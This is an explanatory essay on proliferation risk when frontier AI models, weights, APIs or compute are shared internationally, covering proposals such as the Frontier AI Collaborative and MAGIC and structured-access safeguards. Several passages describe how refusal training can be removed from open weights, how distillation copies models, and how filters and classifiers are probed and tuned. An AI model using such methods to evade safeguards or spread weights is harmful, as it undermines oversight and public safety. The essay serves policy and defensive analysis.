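# Proliferation risk in sharing frontier AI access as a global benefit

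## What it means to share frontier AI, and why sharing can spread danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed international access to the gains from AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found calls for it from a United Nations advisory body, which wants to promote development, and from Trump administration officials, who hope to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. The AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included something like it in their statements of purpose. But many of AI's benefits come from the same capabilities as its dangers. A country that receives an advanced AI model, or the machines and skills to build one, may also receive help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and so may people inside that country whom nobody intended to equip.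 This spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals is called proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. How much proliferation to expect depends on what is shared, and people use "sharing AI" to mean at least six different things.

### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a chemistry question. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Some definitions also include potential danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous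 enough to threaten public safety. It says "could" because regulators may have to act before anyone knows what a model can do. The first definition works better for questions of sharing because it leaves open whether a particular model is dangerous.

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. To train the model, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

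A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Running it takes chips and electricity, though far less than training did, and copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. A developer could therefore, in principle, give the model to a hundred countries for little more than the price of giving it to one, which is much of the appeal of sharing. But a stolen copy works as well as one the developer chose to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

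### Six things to share

Dennis and colleagues sort what could be shared by stage of production: the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems generate. For assessing proliferation risk, it is more useful to rank these options by how much control the provider loses.

Money comes first on that scale. A company or government can share part of the profits from AI, and the recipient can spend the money on clinics, teachers or AI subscriptions. The giver can't take back what it has already paid, but it can stop later payments, and it hasn't handed over any part of the model.

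A finished application lets people use a model for a purpose the provider has chosen, such as math tutoring or advice on crop disease. As long as the application runs on the provider's computers, the provider can change it or switch it off.

An API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model that stays on its provider's computers. A hospital or a start-up can use an API to build its own products around the model, including products the provider never thought of. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model by training it a little further on their own examples. The provider can monitor the traffic, tighten the filters and close a customer's account, but it cannot recover the answers it has already sent. A developer can use those answers for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities.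 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

A giver can also share compute, meaning the computing power (mainly specialised chips) used to train and run models. The recipient can train a new model, adapt an existing one or run one that somebody else has published, and largely decides which. Dennis and colleagues point out that a supplier can adjust or withdraw cloud access at will. Chips already shipped abroad are harder to take back. In either case, the recipient keeps any models it has already trained or adapted.

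Know-how is the knowledge and skill needed to train, adapt and run advanced models. It spreads through published methods and through people who have learned it. A recipient who has it depends less on any supplier, and no supplier can take it back. However, know-how is of limited use without compute, and Dennis and colleagues point out that large amounts of compute are also of limited use in a country without the engineers to use it.

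Weights come last because they hold most of what the developer paid for in training. The recipient can run the model on local machines, retrain it and pass on copies. A model is called open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats open-weight release as the critical line, because the developer can then no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. Websites that host models can delete them, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a saved copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also offers little protection once the weights are out. One research team undid this training in Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's open-weight model, for under $200 of compute, according to the survey of such experiments in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility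 Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Because a release in one country reaches every other, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

The order is approximate. A generous cloud account may enable more harm than the weights of a weak, outdated model. Weights that a developer delivers under guard to one ministry also pose less risk than weights on a public website, at least until someone at the ministry copies them.

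### Why countries want more than money

Few countries could train a frontier model. The United States and China control far more computing power than anyone else, and Dennis and colleagues describe a chip industry with several chokepoints, each mostly controlled by one company: ASML for the machines that print the circuits, Nvidia for the design of advanced chips. A newcomer can't get past these quickly with money alone. Skilled people are scarce too. Top researchers can earn over $1 million a year at leading firms, and by one report only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. In poorer countries, many people would struggle even to use AI. In January 2025 a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries. About a third of the world's people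 had no reliable internet connection.

Governments in this position hope for growth and better services, such as diagnosis where doctors are few, teaching, and advice to farmers. They also hope for systems suited to local needs. Most leading models work best in English, whereas local developers with the right resources could build for neglected languages, regional diseases, or villages with unreliable internet. Governments also want self-determination, so that their schools, hospitals and public administration don't depend on foreign systems over which the country has no say. Applications and money might do a great deal for growth and health, but a country that wants to help shape the technology needs compute, know-how or weights, which are the hardest for the giver to take back.

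Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. Their grounds include human rights, the luck of where one is born, and every invention's reliance on knowledge built up by all of humanity. They accept that redistributing the financial returns could satisfy this claim without sharing access to the technology. The proliferation problem would become manageable if cash worked as well as access, but it is not clear that cash does. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in cash, since recipients can buy what they need most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer, in effect, that foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions that a useful technology often avoids, and they cite the spread of mobile phones in low-income countries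 as a case where the technology itself brought the benefit.

### One ability, two uses

Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is probably the clearest example. Nearly every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider break in. A program may accept a longer message than it has room for, so that the excess overwrites part of its memory and lets the sender insert instructions. A model that is good at reading code can find such a mistake, and the program's maker and an attacker would use the model in the same way to find it. The maker then writes a patch, a corrected version of the program, which the hospitals and banks that use the program install. The attacker instead writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw before the patch arrives.

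The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also cites a competition in which an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Researchers disagree about whether AI that finds software flaws will help defenders or attackers more. *Frontier AI Regulation* holds that it could eventually favour defenders, if they find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. Zhang is more doubtful, because defenders have to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and because experts in early polls leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. A country with old computer systems and few engineers could receive an excellent flaw-finding model and still patch slowly, while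 an attacker with the same model would not have to keep services such as hospitals running. Yet withholding the model would not make that country safe, because attackers elsewhere may already have one.

The danger also depends heavily on who gains access. A state has engineers, money and time, so a model mostly saves it effort or helps it past a particular obstacle. Even that help can be dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Criminal and terrorist groups usually have some organisation and funds but lack expertise, and a frontier model gives them something like a patient expert. Individuals are far more numerous but have few of these resources, and a model might enable even a complete novice to cause serious harm. In 2025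 several developers released new models with extra model safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model) because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with biological or chemical weapons.

Zhang proposes describing would-be attackers by six attributes rather than by broad labels: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The labels are still useful for thinking about sharing, because each form of sharing reaches different people. A shared supercomputer goes to a government or its universities. An API account may go to anyone with a payment card, and open weights go to everyone at once, including intelligence services. A filter that stops an amateur may barely delay a state. A government that receives weights or trained staff can also pass them on, or lose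 them, to groups that the provider would never have supplied.

Earlier proposals for spreading the benefits of AI could largely ignore proliferation risk because they mainly concerned AI's purpose or profits. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward a "common good principle". According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, it holds that anyone who develops AI far beyond human ability should do so "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by widely shared moral ideals. The principle does not settle who may use the system. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues set out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI firms would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donation would be calculated at marginal rates: nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the portion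 from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the portion from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above. In their example, a firm earning $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would pay about $488 billion, but nobody outside the firm would gain access to its models. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats sharing profits as a goal in its own right, with the Windfall Clause as one method. Researchers already knew that openness had hazards. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* had weighed the effects of releasing source code, scientific results and data, and found the longer-term effects complex. But the proliferation problem became acute only with proposals to share access itself, such as the Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that Ho and colleagues proposed in July 2023 to acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute access to it.

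## The 2023 argument and the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues published their proposal in July 2023, the same month that *Frontier AI Regulation* named the spread of dangerous capabilities the "proliferation problem". The two papers have five authors in common, and their subjects are connected, because an international body that wanted to share frontier AI safely would first have to deal with how capabilities spread when nobody is trying to share them.

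### The proliferation problem

Sharing access to advanced models creates a proliferation risk because they cost much more to train than to run. In 2023, creating one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, so many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

*Frontier AI Regulation* describes three ways that frontier AI can proliferate. Developers may release the weights openly, which was common in 2023 and mostly unregulated. Other developers may reproduce the model by building one that performs at least as well. Keeping a model behind an API slows reproduction but doesn't prevent it. Competitors commonly matched or beat new results within one to two years of the first release, since many of the best models relied on simple algorithms and freely available data. Somebody may also steal the weights, even before the developer has released the model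 to anyone.

The paper gives five cases. Nvidia released StyleGAN, which makes realistic pictures of human faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with its pictures appeared later that year. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later, researchers released OpenFold, which was about as capable, needed much less training data and was easier to run. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, which it didn't announce until December 2021. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A few weeks after that, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on sample answers from a related OpenAI model.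 They took their model, Alpaca, offline because of its cost and doubts about its safety, but the code for repeating the work stayed public.

*Frontier AI Regulation* cautions that these cases may not be typical and that some are harmless or even beneficial. Some are also more worrying than others. With Gopher, one more rich company gained GPT-3's abilities, which does little to help terrorists. LLaMA matters most for a plan to share AI because Meta required people to apply for access and set conditions, but these controls failed after about a week.

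A developer may also release a model's weights without knowing everything the model can do. Capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and users keep finding new ones after release, so the developer might learn only after the weights are out that it should have guarded them. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls open release an important public good but recommends more caution with frontier models. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually don't disclose it until the company has had time to patch it. Developers could likewise hold back the weights of a potentially dangerous model until there is good evidence that they can release them safely.

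### What the Collaborative would do

The Frontier AI Collaborative is one of four international institutions that Ho and colleagues sketch, alongside bodies to assess the science, set safety standards and carry out safety research. They give only a "maybe" to the Collaborative building its own frontier models, which is understandable given the cost. They suggest a partnership between governments and companies that draws on what the industry already has. The Collaborative could contract with a developer for access to existing models, or pay a developer to make something that poor customers need but can't fund.

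The Collaborative would pool money from member states and international development programmes. It could then set prices with fairness in mind and spend some of the money on education and infrastructure, because access would be of little use without them. It would also work with local businesses, charities and governments to learn what people need. Suppose a health ministry wants help for nurses in villages without a doctor. The Collaborative might buy access to a leading model in bulk, pay the developer to improve the model's performance in the local language, and charge the ministry a price it can afford.

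Ho and colleagues argue that such a body could fill three gaps left by ordinary commerce. Commercial systems may not suit every society's values, languages or geography. Companies may set prices that exclude many people. They may also refuse to give outsiders deep access to their models, for fear of imitation, which rules out some socially valuable uses. This last gap is awkward to fill because a company that restricts its API to protect its business also makes it harder for anyone to copy a dangerous capability. If the Collaborative negotiated deeper access for start-ups in fifty countries, it would remove a barrier to proliferation.

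The Collaborative's more modest objective is to serve neglected societies. Its second, which Ho and colleagues present as more speculative, is to give a broad coalition of states a legitimate way to get access to powerful AI. Access could then be a reward for countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might also make a race between great powers less intense, because falling behind would have less serious consequences and the leading powers would hold a smaller share of the technology.

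The coalition could also use its models for protection. Its experts would get a head start on studying the threats that others' systems were likely to pose. The models could fix security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect and counter disinformation campaigns, spot misuse or failures of deployed AI systems, and check whether developers were following the rules.

### Vaccines as a model for sharing AI

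Ho and colleagues suggest Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as possible models for the Collaborative. Gavi pays for innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in low-income countries. It uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine at an agreed price if a company produces it. This gives companies a reason to work on diseases whose victims are poor. The Global Fund mainly gives grants, which countries spend on things like drugs, tests and mosquito nets.

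The financial side carries over to AI fairly well. Donors could promise to pay for a tutoring system in Hausa or a diagnostic model for a neglected tropical disease, and a large buyer can get a better price than a small ministry. But the goods are very different. A clinic can use a dose of vaccine only once, can't copy it, and can't do much with it except prevent the disease. If thieves steal a crate of doses, some children go unvaccinated, but the thieves don't gain the ability to make more vaccine, let alone a weapon. A general-purpose model doesn't run out and has thousands of uses, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. An API account is somewhere in between. The provider can ration it, much as Gavi rations doses, but the user still decides what to ask.

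Vaccines and AI also differ in their effects on other countries. Vaccinating people in one country usually makes outbreaks less likely in neighbouring countries, so donors to Gavi are partly protecting themselves. A model that helps one country's hospitals might also help someone there attack another country's hospitals, so donors to an AI body would be accepting some risk to themselves. They would very likely ask for controls that vaccine donors don't need. Ho and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority that diplomats discussed after the Second World War as precedents for such controls.

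### The dilemma

Ho and colleagues describe the central difficulty in a couple of sentences. Written out as an argument, it looks like this:

1. To achieve its objectives, the Collaborative must either widen access to the benefits of advanced AI considerably or put control of cutting-edge AI into the hands of a broad coalition.
2. The most powerful AI systems are general-purpose, so anyone who receives one also receives abilities that the Collaborative never set out to share.
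3. Some of these abilities are dual-use and could do serious harm.
4. The systems spread easily to people who were not supposed to have them.

Conclusion: it may be difficult for the Collaborative to achieve its objectives without spreading dangerous AI around the world.

This modest conclusion depends on facts about the technology that could have been different. If the best systems were all specialists, the Collaborative could share one that reads X-rays and withhold one that designs viruses. If powerful systems had no seriously harmful uses, it wouldn't matter who copied them. And if nobody could copy or imitate them, the Collaborative could let many countries use one under supervision and cut off anyone who abused it.

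Even then some danger would remain, because a government can misuse a system without copying it. The argument covers two risks. A member of the Collaborative might use its access against other countries, or it might mean well but let the weights leak. If the Collaborative screened its members perfectly, it would still have to worry about their computer security.

It is also doubtful that the Collaborative would need the most powerful systems to help poor countries. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that a United Nations scientific panel on AI concluded in November 2026 that countries can instead build narrower systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models to local needs, and so avoid many of the risks. The panel also considered the wider productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. If the panel is right, a Collaborative devoted to development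 could stay behind the frontier and avoid much of the dilemma, but not all of it. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and as the frontier advances, a model that is a year behind may still be able to do a lot of harm. Adapting open-weight models is also possible only because some developer has already released the weights.

The dilemma is much harder to escape if the aim is to equip a coalition of states, because an old or narrow model would not be enough. To calm a race between great powers, the coalition would need a model nearly as capable as theirs. To fix the flaws in a power grid before attackers find them, it would need a model at least as good at finding flaws as the attackers' own, and such a model could also be used for attacks. Ho and colleagues expect developers to build such defensive systems from highly capable general-purpose models. The systems, along with their source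 code and algorithms, "may pose an exceptional misuse risk".

The Collaborative could partly solve this problem by sharing the protection but not the model. Its staff could run the model, look for flaws in member countries' software and send out patches. Members would get safer hospitals and power stations but no tool for attacking anyone. Whether this would satisfy them depends on what they mean by control of powerful AI. It could mean a vote on how one closely guarded installation is run, or it could mean a copy in every capital, which carries a far greater proliferation risk. Ho and colleagues don't say which they mean, although their emphasis on restricting the movement of weights suggests the single installation.

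They also point out that defence would be especially useful if training costs fell so sharply that many people could build dangerous models. In that case the Collaborative would add less to the danger, since much of what a member could leak would be available elsewhere. But a head start only helps if the coalition's model can do something that other models can't yet do, so a theft would still do harm.

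### The proposed remedies

To manage the risk, Ho and colleagues mostly propose rules for the organisation. They want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, and members who understand the risks of present and future models. Members would also have to understand what those risks mean for how the Collaborative distributes models and secures itself, especially the limits on moving its weights. This matters because each of these controls takes away something that a member hoped to gain by joining. A government that expected its own copy of a frontier model, and then found out that the weights would always stay in another country, would have strong reason to press for looser rules. That dispute is less likely if all members understand the terms from the start, although they can still reinterpret the mandate once a model turns out to be more useful than they expected.

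The Collaborative might also have to exclude states that are likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways. This would reduce the risk from hostile members but not from careless or poorly defended ones. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from a peaceful government with few security engineers, and many of the societies that commercial AI serves worst probably have governments like that. Someone would also have to decide which states count as peaceful. A strict test could rule out most countries with large armed forces, including the leading developers' home countries, and the coalition would lose some of the breadth that was supposed to make it legitimate.

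As an alternative to exclusion, Ho and colleagues suggest admitting only states that take part in a governance regime. This is again a bargain of access for regulation, and it can only work if access is worth more to a government than the freedom it gives up. A state is unlikely to accept limits on its military use of AI in return for an app that identifies crop diseases. A stricter regime therefore has to offer more powerful AI, which brings back the proliferation risk.

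They think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits, but they doubt it would compete well with other ways of helping poor countries, because the obstacles go much deeper than lack of access. This doubt would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. Because of proliferation, they also call the viability of the plan for a coalition with powerful AI unclear. The plan depends on finding AI that is strong enough to improve international stability and that the Collaborative can still keep from spreading. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) more briefly describes a "difficult tension" between sharing AI's benefits and preventing the proliferation of dangerous systems.

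Ho and colleagues offer a more technical answer to the same conflict in another proposal, an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The researchers would need access to advanced models, and might copy the weights, use a model's answers to imitate it or work out how to build another. Besides restricting membership and compartmentalizing information, the project could give researchers only the access their work requires. An API is often enough for designing tests for dangerous behaviour, while studying a model's internals requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the latest model. The Collaborative could also limit access to what each purpose requires, but this would be harder because a country's uses for AI are more difficult to predict than a research project's experiments.

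### One laboratory for the world

Three months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a far more drastic proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but often means AI able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC's members would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Regulation* had mentioned 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many, as a possible first marker for new state-of-the-art models, so the ban would have covered models well below the next generation.

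Governments would enforce the ban mainly through the companies that rent out computing power, which already track large training runs. They would also monitor advanced chips and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. As better algorithms made powerful models cheaper to train, governments would have to lower the limit. The laboratory would somewhat resemble a nuclear weapons site. Its most sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and risk prison if they leaked secrets.

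MAGIC deals with the dilemma by sharing results before systems. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps in medicine, from narrow AI that works on a single kind of problem. Reviewers would check that each result posed no safety risk, and the laboratory would then give it to all members, since sharing it with one more costs almost nothing. Miotti stated a stricter rule in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, under which the laboratory would release nothing it hadn't first shown to be safe. This test is much easier to apply to a drug formula than to a general-purpose model, which can do things its developers haven't thought of.

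Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may directly reduce security. They would therefore invite as many countries as possible to join the ban but only a few people to join the most advanced research. They would also vet safety research before giving it to member states, because a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful.

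If the ban held, MAGIC would probably limit proliferation better than the Collaborative could. But the proposal depends almost entirely on whether such a ban is politically feasible, which the paper deliberately leaves aside. Most members would receive benefits that others had chosen, a poor arrangement for a government that wants to help shape the technology. MAGIC may also only postpone the dilemma. If the laboratory later judged its general-purpose systems safe enough, member states might deploy them across their economies, and many actors would then have powerful general-purpose AI.

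### The reply from advocates of openness

Many people in AI distrusted guarding models so closely. Mozilla's October 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has more than 1,800 signatories, including Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa. They accept that malicious people can abuse open models, but say that this has always been true of proprietary technology too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm. They also warn that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power and hurt competition.

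The statement's argument applies to the Collaborative, although the statement is not about it. Open models already fill two of the gaps that the Collaborative is supposed to fill, because their weights are usually free and anyone can examine and adapt them. A country would still need chips, electricity and engineers, but it wouldn't need an international body to decide whether it deserved access. The worry about power also seems fair, since even the Collaborative, a less extreme example than MAGIC, would judge which governments were peaceful enough to have advanced AI.

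The signatories don't give enough support for their claim that scrutiny makes AI safer. They write that they have seen this happen repeatedly, but they don't name a case. Scrutiny improves ordinary software because the maker can patch the flaws that people report. But if researchers discover that an open-weight model gives good advice on making a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. Scrutiny would still help developers improve the next model and help governments prepare. Whether those benefits are worth the risk depends on how much harm people could do with those copies, and in 2023 nobody had the evidence to settle that.

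The two camps were closer than this suggests. The signatories say they disagree about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and *Frontier AI Regulation* wanted special caution only for models at the frontier. The camps disagree mainly about whether the developer of a very capable model, of which there are few, must show that it is safe before releasing the weights, or whether those who want to restrict it must show that it is dangerous. A Collaborative concerned about proliferation would have to put the burden of proof on the developer.

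### Whether such a body exists

As of early December 2026, no body like the Collaborative appears to be operating, and researchers are still writing proposals. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of countries it calls "AI bridge powers" could build its own frontier models, and that this is essential to their sovereignty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

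Forethought's proposal addresses proliferation by treating founding members and outside countries differently. The founding members, nine not counting any that join later, would each hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted API access and a share of the equity. This would limit how many countries hold the weights while giving the others a reason to cooperate. The arrangement would also be very unequal, and the proposal itself describes it as unjust to most of the world's population. The proposal is explicitly a work in progress.

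Governments have moved further on cooperation and oversight than on access. Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that in June 2026 the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", while China promoted a global cooperation organisation. A month later, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organisation is meant to promote international cooperation and governance for the benefit of all humanity, but Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no plan to buy, build or distribute frontier models.

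The subject came up again at the United Nations in September. More than 20 leaders called for mandatory safety tests and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to ensure that no country or person misses out on AI's fundamental benefits, which is closer to the Collaborative's purpose. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. This is the recipient's side of the dilemma, since countries without frontier models can see a control as exclusion even when the countries that have them consider it prudent.

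In November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres had earlier proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to the General Assembly, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). The regional pools would let countries run and adapt models, but countries would still have to get the models elsewhere.

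## Structured access to models held by their developers

Applications and APIs let a country use a frontier model without having a copy of it, and hundreds of millions of people already use models this way. This kind of sharing would be easy for something like the Collaborative to set up, since developers have already built the system and would keep the weights. Whether it also keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading depends on how well a developer can control the way people it doesn't know use the model.

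### Use without possession

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, set out the theory behind this arrangement. AI researchers had been debating whether to publish only a paper, the paper and the code, or everything including the weights. A developer who publishes too little is of no use to honest engineers, but one who publishes enough for them has often published enough for attackers as well, so there may be no amount that is both useful and safe. Shevlane proposed treating a model as a tool as well as information, so that developers can let people use it without giving them a copy.

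Under structured access, the developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to those that people can use safely. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying the model or working out how to rebuild it. Both tasks are very difficult if the model is on the user's own machine, as the Llama 2-Chat experiment showed. Someone who can only send requests to a remote server can't retrain the model.

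Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. The general public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to help them defend software. Anthropic could offer both versions only because it kept the weights. The most important filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights could leave them out.

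Structured access tries to address the Collaborative's dilemma by giving recipients a general-purpose system without giving them everything it can do. It also tries to make powerful systems spread less easily. It can succeed at one and fail at the other, because a filter that blocks every question about weapons does not stop a thief from copying the weights.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a Kenyan hospital group wants a model to look for security flaws in the group's appointment software. When she opens an account, the provider checks who she is. It may ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and it can estimate her location from her internet connection. These checks are fairly weak. When a US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it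 suspended both models for everyone.

The engineer then accepts the terms of use, which typically forbid her to break into other people's systems or to train a competing model on the answers. They don't physically prevent either, but they give the provider grounds to close her account.

When she sends her request, smaller AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of a harmful task. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests on a scale from benign to plainly harmful. Ambiguous requests fall in the middle. They clearly concern security but might be defensive, and Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example. The classifiers block these requests as well as the harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin,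 a request that gets through because the classifier was slightly wrong or slightly fooled will usually be harmless.

The Kenyan engineer's request would therefore probably not reach Fable 5. Anthropic would notify her and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that might still find many of the flaws. A request that looked clearly safe, such as one for help with the layout of the appointment page, would have reached Fable 5. Fable 5 has had refusal training, so it might decline a request that the classifiers missed. The classifiers also check the model's answers and can stop one whose danger wasn't obvious from the question.

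The provider also keeps records, which let it find patterns that no single request would reveal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention of customer data for this model so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. A question about a flaw in one hospital's software is ordinary, but a customer who asks the same question about fifty unrelated companies looks more like someone preparing a crime, and the provider can suspend the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of alignment training, blocking and monitoring.

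Each of these steps burdens honest users. The hospital has to let a foreign company store its requests for a month, and it gets a weaker model's help with a problem that could close its wards. A bank among the trusted partners could have put the same question to Mythos 5. Security engineers are scarce in much of the world, so the countries that would gain most from automated flaw-finding may also be the ones whose engineers most often get the weaker model.

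### Grades of access

Providers can give users deeper access to a model, or set its filters to block fewer requests. These are separate choices, and anyone planning to share AI would have to make both for each group of recipients.

A chat application is the most limited form of access. People type questions and read the answers, so a farmer or a teacher needs only a phone and a connection. The provider controls the whole product, and a person typing by hand can ask only a limited number of questions in a day. An API adds automation, so the hospital group could run a service that sorts incoming patients by urgency. But automation also lets an attacker try thousands of wordings against the filters, or collect thousands of answers for distillation. An API also puts other software between the provider and the person asking. If ten thousand patients use the hospital's service, the provider may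 see only one customer sending many questions, and it has to rely on the hospital to notice if a patient is misusing it.

Some APIs allow fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts the model to a customer's needs. A university could train it on examples in a neglected language or on the records of a regional disease. This grade of access probably comes closest to what countries want when they ask for systems suited to local needs without their own copy. But fine-tuning can dangerously weaken the model's earlier training, including its training to refuse harmful requests. The provider can manage this risk better than it could after an open release, because it runs the training itself. It can inspect the examples, test the altered model before anyone uses it, and keep the separate classifiers in place.

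Researchers often need more access than ordinary customers. They may want to see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words or its internal activity as it answers, or to use a version without refusal training. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that structured access for academics and other outsiders would let more people, including social scientists and ethicists, evaluate the models that companies build. It also raises the questions of how a wide range of institutions could get equitable access and who would be responsible for preventing misuse. Such access is particularly valuable to countries that depend on a foreign model, because their own scientists could check the model rather than rely on the provider's claims. But it also reveals more information that could help someone imitate the model. A provider can reduce that risk by running the experiments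 on its own computers and returning only the results, though this makes the research slower and narrower.

Mythos 5 is an example of the other kind of choice, since its users got fewer filters but not necessarily a deeper view of the model. OpenAI does something similar with a model for life sciences research, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the model's protections. A vaccine laboratory asks many questions that would look alarming from a stranger, so filters strict enough for the public would make the model nearly useless to it. A provider that knows who is asking can allow more of those questions.

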